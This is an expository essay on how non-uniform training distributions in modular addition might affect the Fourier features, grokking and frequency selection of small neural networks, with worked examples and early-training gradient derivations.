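# Non-uniform input sampling in modular addition and its effect on learned Fourier features

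## Modular addition, its Fourier solution and the uniform dataset

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, the modulus. For whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, (a + b) mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Hours on a clock face add this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), an early analysis of how neural networks do modular addition, gives the example 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). For p = 5, a table of every possible sum has 25 cells.

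| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In modular addition, the inputs a and b are the operands, a combination (a, b) is a pair, and the p possible values are the residues. Small neural networks that learn modular addition usually develop weights that vary over the residues like a sine or cosine. These periodic patterns, called Fourier features, let a network add numbers by adding angles. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from datasets in which every pair is equally likely to appear.

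### The usual experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, set the pattern for later work. They trained a small transformer on tables of arithmetic operations with p = 97. For each run, they trained on a random share of the table and tested the network on the remaining cells. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used p = 113 and trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,830. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, used p = 97 and also trained on 30% of the pairs. A prime modulus is convenient because every periodic pattern then passes through all p residues before it repeats.

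Each operand enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p numbers with a 1 in the operand's position and 0 everywhere else. The network returns p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer c, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. Training lowers a loss that shrinks as the correct answer's logit rises relative to the others. Most set-ups add weight decay, which shrinks all parameters towards zero at every step.

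One-hot inputs don't encode the order of the residues, since the vector for 3 is as far from the vector for 4 as from the vector for 90. Power and colleagues note that under this coding a network cannot distinguish addition modulo p − 1 from multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo p, because the two tables are the same up to a renaming of symbols. The network therefore has to learn any order among the residues from the training pairs, which is one reason to expect the choice of pairs to matter.

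### The Fourier solution

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a trained one-layer transformer and found that it turns addition into rotation. Let k be a frequency, the number of cycles a feature makes over the p residues, and let w = 2πk/p. The transformer computes the sum as follows.

1. The first layer of weights places operand a on a circle at the angle wa, which means that it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b.
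2. The middle layers multiply these numbers to obtain the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate c, the output weights turn the result back by the angle wc, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network adds up these cosines over all the frequencies it uses. The total is the logit for c.

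The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 only if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which means that c is the right answer. Reducing a + b mod p needs no separate step, because full turns leave the cosine unchanged.

With p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and frequency k = 1, each residue spans 72 degrees, so the operands sit at 216 and 288 degrees. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of residue 2. The logits are 1 for c = 2, about 0.31 for c = 1 and 3, and about −0.81 for c = 0 and 4. With k = 2, each residue spans 144 degrees. The logit for c = 2 is still 1, but c = 1 and 3 now get about −0.81, and c = 0 and 4 get about 0.31. Summing the logits over both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

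Extra frequencies are nearly indispensable when the modulus is large. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the closest wrong answers are 1/113 of a turn from the right one and have a cosine of 0.9985, so the correct logit leads by only 0.0015. Changing the frequency k changes which wrong answers are closest, but not the gap. Combining several frequencies widens the gap because a wrong answer that is close at one frequency is usually far off at another. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five cosines have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away, score about 2.6. A network could also widen a tiny gap by increasing its weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, give this as the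 reason their networks use several frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues found evidence that the transformer computes this way in its logits as well as in its periodic-looking weights. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

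A plain two-layer network has no attention mechanism, so its activation function, the nonlinear step between the layers, must do the multiplication. If a neuron's input weights follow cos(wa + φ), where φ is a shift or phase, then squaring the sum of its two inputs produces a term in cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete current account. He and colleagues found that the output weights settle at the same frequency as the input weights and at twice their phase, so each neuron's output favours the correct answer, with some noise. When the neurons of one frequency have evenly spread phases, the noise cancels except for a factor that depends on a − b, which leaves smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b. In a web companion to the paper, they calculate the scores for an idealised network with p = 23 and the operands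 3 and 7. On a relative scale, the correct answer, 10, scores 10.5, the false peaks at 6 and 14 score 4.75, and all other answers score −1.

Details vary between networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that transformers similar to Nanda's often combine the two circles differently, and that networks switch sharply between the methods as width and attention strength change. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm. In the hand-built networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), square-wave input weights gave higher accuracy than cosines with the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, while cosines did better with a quadratic activation. Memana's *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training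 a network with one neuron does not force that neuron to settle on a single frequency.

### Grokking and frequency selection

Power and colleagues noticed that networks on these tables can fit their training pairs long before they solve the held-out pairs, and named this delayed generalisation grokking. Their best-known curve comes from division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen pairs took close to a million steps to reach that level.

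Looking inside the network makes the delay easier to understand. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes over the data. The Fourier circuit then grew until about pass 9,400, while test accuracy barely moved. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. For two-layer networks, He and colleagues describe a similar process in three stages. The network first memorises the training pairs using a rough Fourier solution. Weight decay then prunes the minor frequencies in each neuron until the network gets unseen pairs right, and a slow clean-up follows.

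The role of weight decay in grokking is less settled. Nanda's transformers did not grok without some form of regularisation. Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that a two-layer network needs none, and Power and colleagues produced their well-known grokking curve without weight decay. The amount of weight decay does matter. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained on 80% of the table after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and failed on unseen pairs. At 0.0001 it generalised but still memorised the wrong labels, at 0.0005 it generalised and did not retain them, and at 0.001 it did not converge.

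A network's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, but training often keeps only a few and drops the rest, a process called frequency selection. Because k and p − k describe the same wave, training selects from (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Nanda's transformer made significant use of 5 out of 56. Pearce and colleagues' 24-neuron network, trained modulo 67, kept frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26 out of a possible 33. Other runs kept different sets, depending largely on their random starting weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also finds a small set in networks trained with p = 31.

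Wide two-layer networks can instead learn every frequency. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a network with 512 neurons trained on all 529 pairs for p = 23 used all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that neurons spread almost equally over the frequencies after training on every pair. According to a theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a two-layer network with quadratic activation and at least 4(p − 1) neurons uses every frequency if it separates right from wrong answers by the widest possible margin over the full table.

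Width alone does not explain the contrast. For p = 113, the theorem requires 448 neurons, and Nanda's transformer had 512 in its hidden layer but still kept only five frequencies. The transformer also used attention, a different activation and strong weight decay, and it was trained on only 30% of the pairs. Comparing these studies cannot separate the effects of those factors.

### What "uniform" assumes

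Descriptions of the standard dataset seldom go further than "a random share of all pairs". That phrase packs in several assumptions.

- Each operand takes every value equally often. Its marginal distribution, meaning the sampling probabilities of that operand taken alone, is 1/p for every residue.
- The operands are independent, so that knowing a gives no information about b.
- All answers are equally common. In the full table each c belongs to exactly p pairs.
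- Every training pair has the same weight in the loss.
- The training set differs from the test set only by chance. A random draw decides which pairs go where, and the test score is a plain average over the pairs left out.

The equal answer counts follow from the two conditions on the operands, but only one operand needs to be uniform. If b is uniform and independent of a, then a + b is uniform modulo p, however skewed a is. A dataset can therefore have perfectly balanced answers even when its inputs are badly unbalanced.

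Wang and colleagues come closest to stating these conditions formally, in a theorem about the early training of a two-layer network initialized with small weights. The theorem assumes that, given either operand, the other operand and the answer are each uniform over the p residues. This implies equal marginals, independent operands and equal answer counts. A random subset meets the condition only on average. With p = 113 and 30% of the pairs, a given value of a appears in about 34 training pairs, typically give or take five, and is never paired with about 79 values of b. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting errors in the gradient average to zero over random draws, with a variance that shrinks as the modulus grows. The errors from a deliberate skew would not average out, because the skew biases the gradient in the same direction in every draw.

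Even the standard set-up can weight training pairs unequally. The two-layer network of He and colleagues applies the same input weights to both operands, so it treats (a, b) and (b, a) as the same input, and a training pair whose mirror image is also in the training set effectively counts double. In their run on 75% of the pairs, the network fitted these doubled pairs first. By step 1,000 its accuracy on the training pairs without a mirror image in the training set had dropped to zero, and it did not fit them until about step 2,200. The run still finished with clean Fourier features, so the accidental two-to-one imbalance changed the order of learning but not the kind of solution. This is mild evidence of robustness, though only to a mild imbalance.

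When p is prime, the complete uniform dataset also gives no nonzero frequency an advantage over another. Multiplying a, b and c by the same nonzero number modulo p only reorders the table, and a suitable multiplier turns any nonzero frequency into any other. Sampling small numbers, or pairs in which a is close to b, more often than the rest generally breaks this symmetry. Would Fourier features still form under such sampling, and would the sampling then affect which frequencies survive and how accurate the solution is on the rare pairs?

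## What non-uniform sampling can mean

A training set for modular addition can depart from the uniform table in several ways. Four of them need separate names because an experimenter can often change one without changing the others. Let P(a, b) be the probability of sampling the pair (a, b), which is 1/p² for every pair in the uniform dataset.

- **Skewed marginals with independent operands.** Some residues are commoner than others, but a gives no information about b. The sampling probability is then a product, P(a, b) = P_A(a)P_B(b), where P_A and P_B are the two marginal distributions.
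- **A long tail over whole pairs.** A few pairs come up constantly and most come up rarely, whatever residues they contain. The pair (12, 80) might be common while (12, 81) is rare.
- **Correlated operands.** Knowing a helps to predict b. For example, b is usually close to a.
- **Missing regions.** Some pairs have a sampling probability of zero, so coverage is incomplete. The standard experiment also withholds pairs, but it picks them at random, whereas a missing region follows a pattern.

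In practice these departures tend to overlap. With p = 97, for example, leaving out every pair in which both operands exceed 48 leaves each residue above 48 with 49 partners, while the others keep all 97. This gap therefore also skews the marginals and makes the operands dependent. A gap defined by the difference b − a skews neither the marginals nor the distribution of answers. If training omits 48 of the 97 differences modulo 97, every residue keeps 49 partners. Every answer also keeps 49 pairs, because exactly one pair has a given answer and difference.

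The same trick isolates correlation between the operands. Here a is drawn uniformly and b = a + d mod 97, where d lies between −5 and 5 in 90% of draws and takes one of the other 86 values in the rest. Each operand is still uniform on its own. The answers are also uniform, because a + b = 2a + d mod 97 and, for odd p, doubling only reorders the residues.

### Zipf's law on operands and on pairs

Word counts in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r^s. With an exponent of s = 1, the most common item is twice as common as the second and three times as common as the third. The figures below are for a single operand with p = 97.

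1. The terms 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/97 add up to 5.157. Dividing each term by this total turns them into probabilities.
2. The commonest residue has probability 1/5.157 = 0.194, and the rarest has 0.194/97 = 0.0020. Under uniform sampling each would have 0.0103.
3. The squared terms 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/97² add up to 1.635, so the squared probabilities add up to 1.635/5.157² = 0.0615.
4. The effective sample size, defined as one over that sum, is 16.3 residues out of 97.

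If the two operands follow the law independently, the sum of squares for the pairs is the product of the sums for the operands, so the effective sample size is 16.27² ≈ 265 of the 9,409 pairs. If the law applies to whole pairs instead, the same calculation covers 9,409 ranks. The terms add up to 9.727 and their squares to 1.645, so the effective sample size is 9.727²/1.645 ≈ 57.5 pairs.

In both cases the most common pair is 9,409 times as likely as the rarest, so the difference between 265 and 57.5 comes from how much probability the top pairs hold. The most common pair accounts for 10.3% of draws under the whole-pair law and 3.8% with independent operands. The rarest pair is also more likely under the whole-pair law, at about 11 in a million against 4 in a million with independent operands.

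Effective sample size comes from survey statistics and measures the precision of a weighted average, not how much a network can learn. Sampling uniformly from 265 pairs gives the same effective sample size as drawing both operands independently from a Zipf distribution, but only Zipf sampling can give the network the other 9,144 pairs.

For p = 97, the examples so far compare like this:

| Training distribution | Operand marginals | Answers | Commonest pair relative to rarest | Effective sample size |
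|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | uniform | uniform | 1 | 9,409 |
| Zipf a, uniform b, independent | a skewed | uniform | 97 | 1,578 |
| Zipf a and Zipf b, independent | both skewed | skewed | 9,409 | 265 |
| Zipf over pairs in random order | skewed by chance | skewed by chance | 9,409 | 57.5 |
| b within 5 of a in 90% of draws | uniform | uniform | 70 | 1,315 |
| 48 of 97 differences missing | uniform | uniform | 1 among pairs present | 4,753 |

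Under the whole-pair law, ranking the pairs at random also skews the frequencies of individual residues considerably. Each residue in the top pair appears in at least a tenth of all draws in its position. The effective number of residues for each operand is typically about 36 of 97, and the same is true of the answers, since each answer also comes from 97 pairs. A long-tailed distribution over pairs is therefore a poor way to study pair-level imbalance alone unless the experimenter also balances the rows, columns and answers.

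### Skewed inputs with balanced answers

When the operands are independent, the probability of an answer c is a sum over every way of reaching it:

P(c) = Σₐ P_A(a) P_B(c − a), with c − a taken modulo p.

This operation is a circular convolution of the two marginals. If b is uniform, P_B equals 1/p everywhere and factors out of the sum, leaving (1/p) Σₐ P_A(a) = 1/p, so one uniform operand is enough to balance the answers. If both operands follow Zipf's law, with 0 as the most common residue and 96 as the rarest, the answers are also skewed. The most common answer is 0, with probability 0.041, and the rarest is 96, with probability 0.004.

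In modular addition, skewing one operand and leaving the other uniform thus separates input skew from label skew. This separation is harder in other tasks. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, varied the two independently for aᵇ mod c. To make outcomes uniform, they chose an outcome first and then redrew a, b and c until aᵇ mod c equalled it. Because an outcome must be smaller than c, this procedure favoured larger values of c, so balancing the labels skewed one of the inputs.

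Even when all answers are equally frequent, one operand can help predict the answer. If a follows Zipf's law with 0 as its most common value and b is uniform, a network given only b = 10 can predict 10 and be right 19% of the time. The framework of Wang and colleagues captures this dependence with probability signatures, which are conditional probability tables of the training data, such as the probability of each answer given one operand, or of one operand given the other. These tables appear in the leading terms of the gradient early in training. The probability of sampling an operand value separately multiplies the whole gradient of that value's input weights.

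Under their equations, skewing a while keeping b uniform affects the two sets of input weights differently. The weights for a keep their uniform tables, but common values receive larger gradients than rare ones. The weights for b receive equal factors, but their tables are skewed because the distribution of answers given b is P_A shifted by b. In the example where b is usually close to a, all the factors are equal and the tables for both operands are skewed.

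### Sorted and shuffled ranks

Zipf's law fixes how unequal the residues' probabilities are but not which residue gets which rank, and this assignment matters for Fourier features. The size of the distribution's Fourier coefficient at frequency k measures its effect. If each residue x sits at the angle 2πkx/p on a circle of radius 1, this size is the distance from the centre to the average of the positions, weighted by probability. It is 0 at every nonzero frequency for a uniform distribution, and 1 if a single residue has all the probability.

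Suppose first that the residues are in order of how common they are, with 0 the most common, 1 the next, and so on up to 96. At frequency 1, the common residues are next to each other on the circle, so the average shifts towards them and the coefficient has size 0.59. At frequency 48, neighbouring residues are on nearly opposite sides of the circle and largely cancel, so the size is 0.13. The coefficients in between fall steadily, for example from 0.48 at frequency 2 to 0.25 at frequency 10.

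Shuffling the ranks removes this slope. The squared coefficients over all nonzero frequencies have the same sum in any order, because the sum depends only on the effective sample size. A random shuffle spreads that sum evenly across frequencies on average, so the typical coefficient size is 0.23 at every frequency. The sorted law's coefficients are larger than this at frequencies 1 to 12 and smaller at the other 36. Any single shuffle will favour some frequencies by chance, so one shuffled run isn't a clean control.

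An arrangement between the two assigns the ranks to residues in steps of five (0, 5, 10, 15 and so on, wrapping around at 97). This moves the coefficient of 0.59 from frequency 1 to frequency 39, since 5 × 39 is one more than a multiple of 97, but leaves the probabilities and the set of coefficient sizes unchanged. If networks trained on the sorted law favoured frequency 1, training on this arrangement would show whether the preference moves with the coefficient to frequency 39 or is for small frequencies in general.

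Because the distribution of the answers is the convolution of the operand distributions, each of its Fourier coefficients is the product of the operands' coefficients at the same frequency. With two sorted Zipf operands, the answers have a coefficient of 0.35 at frequency 1 and 0.02 at frequency 48. If one operand is uniform, its coefficient is zero at every nonzero frequency, so the answers' coefficients are also zero there and the answers are balanced.

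### Sampling against loss weighting

Loss weighting makes common pairs count for more without drawing them more often. It draws pairs uniformly and multiplies the loss of pair i by 9,409 × Pᵢ, where Pᵢ is the pair's probability under the equivalent non-uniform sampling. If gᵢ is the gradient of the unweighted loss on pair i, both methods have the same average gradient, Σ Pᵢgᵢ. Loss weighting gives exactly this average when every step uses the full table. Under plain gradient descent, non-uniform sampling approaches the same path if the steps are small enough for the noise to average out.

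Sampling and loss weighting produce different noise when training uses minibatches, the small random groups of examples used for each step. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) derive the variance of each method in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. For a single draw, the mean squared gradient is Σ Pᵢ|gᵢ|² under sampling and 9,409 × Σ Pᵢ²|gᵢ|² under loss weighting. If all the gradients are equally large, the loss weighting value is larger by a factor of 9,409 divided by the effective sample size. That factor is about 36 for two Zipf operands and 164 for Zipf pairs.

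An and colleagues show what such noise can do in a toy problem with one parameter and two minima. The better minimum belongs to a group that should count for 60% but makes up only 10% of the data, so loss weighting multiplies its gradients by six. At a learning rate of 0.5, a run that started near the better minimum jumped to the worse one within a few steps. Resampling the groups in a 40:60 ratio kept the run near the better minimum. The same variance formula applies to a study of modular addition, though such a study would use weights to create a bias rather than to correct one, as they did.

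Adaptive optimisers widen the difference. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) shows that when the two averages use the same decay rate, the size of the step is 1/√(1 + σ²/m²) times the learning rate, where m is the estimated mean of the gradient and σ² is its estimated variance. Gradients with the same average can therefore produce steps of different sizes if their variances differ.

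With one-hot inputs, the weights for an operand value receive a loss gradient only from batches that contain it. If a fraction f of batches contain it and the gradient is the same size each time, the mean gradient is f times that size and the root mean square is √f times it, so Adam's typical step is √f. In batches of 64 pairs, the rarest Zipf operand value appears about 12% of the time and gets steps of about 0.35, while the most common gets steps close to 1. Weighting the loss on the full table instead gives the rare value a small but steady gradient, which Adam rescales to a step of 1. A 97-fold imbalance under plain gradient descent becomes roughly threefold with sampled batches and nearly vanishes with full-table weighting. This calculation ignores changes in the gradient during training and the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator, but it suggests that applying a Zipf law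 to the loss could have a much weaker effect than applying it to the sampling.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect for rare answers. Under gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones, while Adam was less sensitive to the imbalance. The same pattern appeared in language transformers, image networks and linear models. The effect of skewed sampling in modular addition could therefore depend on the optimiser as much as on the skew.

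Sampling can also miss rare pairs. With two independent Zipf operands, the rarest pair comes up about once in 250,000 draws, so after 100,000 draws there is a 67% chance that the network has never seen it. Under uniform sampling, the network would have seen it about 11 times on average. The problem is worse if the experimenter draws one training set and reuses it. A set of 2,823 draws, equal to 30% of the table, would contain about 2,440 different pairs under uniform sampling with replacement but only about 1,140 under the whole-pair Zipf law. Loss weighting over the full table keeps every pair in training, however small its weight.

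Whether a pair is rare or absent may matter more than its exact weight. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with loss weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after enough training the unregularised networks classified about the same share of images as dogs whatever the weights. Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect that loss weights did not correct. An L2 penalty, a form of weight decay, restored some of the weights' influence. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments with broadly similar results, but found that the penalty restored this influence only when the training data were balanced. These experiments used images and weighted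 whole classes, so they are only an analogy for modular addition, where most set-ups use weight decay.

### The test distribution

When the training data is skewed, measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the test pairs are sampled. Suppose a network gets every sum right when both operands are among the 20 most common residues and every other sum wrong. It scores 49% on test pairs whose operands are drawn independently from a Zipf distribution, but only 4% on pairs drawn uniformly from the addition table. A skewed test set can therefore hide failure on rare pairs, and switching from a skewed test set to a uniform one can look like a loss of ability even though the network hasn't changed.

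Covariate shift means training on one input distribution and testing on another, with the same rule for the answers. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case with many operands, where the training inputs contain extra zeros, as in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024), and the test inputs are uniform. It proves a lower bound on the gap between test loss and training loss. In the two-operand case with p = 97, about 98% of uniform test pairs contain no zero. If the average loss is at least ε on those pairs and at most δ on the training distribution, the gap is at least 0.98ε − δ. The bound shows that a uniform test will reveal a failure on pairs without zeros if there is one, but it does not imply that the network will fail on them.

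Testing on both distributions separates the two effects. Africa and colleagues tested their models on two sets with uniform operands, one with the outcomes those operands produced and one with balanced outcomes. For modular addition, the equivalent is to report accuracy over the uniform table and under the training distribution, and to separate pairs that were rare in training from pairs that were absent.

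## Theory of early training: how the data distribution enters frequency selection

Frequency selection begins while the weights are still small and the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. The gradient is simple at this stage, so theorists can track individual frequencies from random initialization. They have done this for uniformly sampled operands, and their equations extend to non-uniform sampling.

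### Competition inside a neuron

He and colleagues track every frequency inside every neuron. For each frequency, the neuron's input weights contain a wave of size α and phase φ, and its output weights contain a wave of size β and phase ψ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ is zero when the output phase is exactly twice the input phase. For the full table and a quadratic activation, the three quantities change as follows:

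dα/dt ≈ 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p α² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

None of these equations refers to another frequency or neuron, so all the waves grow in parallel. The misalignment drifts towards zero, and as it does, cos D approaches 1 and growth speeds up. Once the phases agree, a wave of size x grows at a rate proportional to x², which is faster than exponential growth. If the wave at one frequency starts at size 1.1 and the wave at another starts at 1, the second has only reached 10 by the time the first reaches 110.

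He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which a frequency is more likely to win if it has a large size and a small misalignment at initialisation. They prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. With ReLU, the frequencies separate less cleanly. Neurons that started with a single frequency k developed small components at other multiples of k. In theory, the push towards the r-th multiple is roughly 1/r² as strong as the main push.

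### How the uniform table produces Fourier waves

This analysis starts by writing the weights as sums of waves, so it assumes that waves are the right units. Wang and colleagues instead derive the waves from the training data. Their network has separate input weights for the two operands. For a single neuron, let u(x) be the weight for a = x, v(y) the weight for b = y, and w(z) the output weight for answer z, with average w̄. For an input h near zero, a smooth activation is approximately c₁h + c₂h²/2. They use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, for which c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is about 0.8.

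Their Proposition 1 gives the early gradient for any training distribution. With a learning rate of 1 and without weight decay, it reads as follows for one neuron:

du(x)/dt ≈ P(a = x) × average of [c₁ + c₂(u(x) + v(b))] × [w(c) − w̄] over examples with a = x

The weight for a = x therefore grows if the neuron's output weight for the correct answer tends to be above average when a = x. The c₁ terms are first-order because they come from the linear part of the activation, and the c₂ terms are second-order. With the uniform table, the equation simplifies in four steps.

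1. Once a is fixed at x, every answer is equally likely, so w(c) − w̄ averages to zero. This removes the c₁ term and the c₂u(x) term.
2. Only the product of v(b) and w(c) − w̄ remains, averaged over b. It depends on one probability signature, the joint table of b and c given a = x.
3. That table has the entry 1/p wherever c = x + b and 0 elsewhere. Apart from the factor 1/p, it is a cyclic shift, which moves every entry of a list x places along and wraps the end round to the start.
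4. A cyclic shift turns most patterns into different patterns, but it turns a wave into the same wave with a new phase. The waves are thus eigenvectors of all p shifts at once, and in the Fourier basis every one of these tables becomes diagonal.

Let û(k) be the Fourier transform of u at frequency k, a complex number that records the size and phase of that wave, and let conj() reverse the sign of the phase. For each nonzero frequency, the equations become

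dû(k)/dt ≈ C conj(v̂(k)) ŵ(k) − λû(k)

dv̂(k)/dt ≈ C conj(û(k)) ŵ(k) − λv̂(k)

dŵ(k)/dt ≈ C û(k) v̂(k) − λŵ(k)

where λ is the weight decay and C is a positive constant. Each frequency again evolves separately. The three waves pull each other towards the phase relation of the Fourier solution, in which the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. Weight decay sets a survival threshold. If the three waves have equal size x and aligned phases, growth of Cx² competes with decay of λx, so only waves that start above λ/C grow. Most neurons shrink to nothing as a result, and a surviving neuron keeps whichever frequency takes off first.

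Wang and colleagues compared the approximate gradient with the true one for p = 113 and 2,000 neurons, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction. They then trained a 50-neuron network on the full table for p = 7 and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half the neurons settled on a dominant frequency, and 93% of those settled on the same frequency in both systems. The agreement is good, but the test was small. It covered only about 25 neurons, and with three possible frequencies, guessing would have been right a third of the time.

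Results with different activations also supported the theory. Tanh has no second-order term at zero, and tanh networks generalised poorly. Quadratic networks, which have only that term, generalised well. So did ReLU networks, although ReLU has a kink at zero and falls outside the derivation. The method also worked for bitwise XOR on 64 symbols, where the signatures share a different set of eigenvectors, the Hadamard patterns of +1 and −1. The trained weights moved towards those patterns. This is evidence that the task's probability tables determine the basis, rather than a general tendency of networks to learn waves.

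This analysis applies to small weights. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the approximation holds throughout training, so it can explain which frequencies lead early on better than which ones remain at the end.

### Why only initialisation can favour a frequency

For prime p, multiplying every residue by the same nonzero number m only reorders the uniform table. Training has the same symmetry, even without a small-weight approximation. If a second training run starts with its weight for residue x equal to the first run's weight for residue mx, in all three sets of weights, it matches the first run exactly, with the residues renamed. A neuron that settles on frequency k in the first run therefore settles on mk in the second.

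If the starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, both starts are equally probable, so training must select k and mk, and hence all nonzero frequencies, equally often. The argument also applies to Adam, which updates every weight by the same rule. When training uses a random subset of the table, the argument holds on average over all possible subsets, though training on any one subset may favour some frequencies by chance.

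The near-even spread of frequencies over neurons in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* fits this prediction. Composite moduli lack the full symmetry because multiplying by a factor of the modulus merges residues instead of renaming them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* counts the learned frequencies over 500 random starts per architecture for the moduli 59 and 66. With modulus 66, frequencies 22 and 33, when learned, had substantially fewer neurons than other frequencies. Waves at these two frequencies repeat every three and every two residues, respectively, and no relabelling turns them into a wave with period 66.

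A skewed marginal usually breaks the symmetry, because renaming the residues by multiplication changes the sampling distribution. One exception is a distribution in which 0 is more common than the other residues, which are all equally likely. Multiplication fixes 0 and permutes the others, so this skew cannot favour one nonzero frequency over another, however strong it is.

### Independent operands with skewed marginals

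Proposition 1 also applies when a and b are independent with unequal marginals r and s. Wang and colleagues do not treat this case, and the equations below are an untested inference from their result.

Once a is fixed at x, the operand b still follows s, and the answer is x + b. Define

t(x) = Σ_b s(b) w(x + b) − w̄

which is the amount by which the neuron's output weights for the likely answers exceed their average. The gradient is then

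du(x)/dt ≈ r(x) [c₁t(x) + c₂u(x)t(x) + c₂ Σ_b s(b)v(b)(w(x + b) − w̄)]

When s is uniform, the sum in t(x) equals w̄, so t(x) is zero and the first two terms vanish, but they are generally nonzero when s is skewed.

The third term changes too, because s(b) now multiplies v(b). If a is uniform, this term contributes (c₂/p) times the conjugate of the transform of s·v at k, times ŵ(k). Multiplying two functions residue by residue mixes their frequencies:

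transform of s·v at k = (1/p) Σ_l ŝ(k − l) v̂(l)

The wave at frequency l affects the growth of û(k) with strength ŝ(k − l). For the uniform distribution, ŝ is 1 at zero and 0 elsewhere, so only l = k contributes and we recover the earlier equation. For the sorted Zipf law with p = 97, a frequency affects itself with strength 1, its neighbours with strength 0.59, and those two steps away with strength 0.48. When the law is shuffled, the typical strength between different frequencies is 0.23.

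The frequencies mix considerably in both cases. With random starting weights, the fraction of a frequency's squared strength that comes from its own wave is, on average, the effective sample size divided by p. For this Zipf law, that fraction is 16.3/97, or about 17%, and the other 83% comes from other frequencies. A skewed distribution of a mixes the frequencies again, because r(x) multiplies the whole bracket.

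Under skewed sampling, the joint tables are no longer pure shifts, and no single basis, including the Fourier basis, makes all of them diagonal. Fourier features may still form, but the derivation that explains them under uniform sampling is no longer enough to explain why.

### A uniform operand and a skewed one

The first-order terms are easiest to see when a is uniform and b is skewed. The factor r(x) is then the same for every x, and the distribution of answers given a is s shifted by a. Keeping only the first-order terms, the equations for a nonzero frequency are

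dû(k)/dt ≈ (c₁/p) conj(ŝ(k)) ŵ(k)

dŵ(k)/dt ≈ (c₁/p) ŝ(k) û(k)

Each wave amplifies the other, so both grow exponentially at the rate c₁|ŝ(k)|/p, minus any weight decay. The first-order terms don't mix frequencies here, because s enters them as a convolution. The weights for b have no first-order gradient, because the answer is uniformly distributed given b.

This growth starts much faster than the growth of the Fourier circuit because the first-order terms contain only one small weight, whereas the second-order terms multiply two. Wang and colleagues used starting weights of about 0.022 in their main experiments. At that scale, with GELU and the sorted Zipf law at p = 97, the first-order push on û(k) is more than 60 times as large as the typical mixing term at frequency 1 and about 15 times as large at frequency 48.

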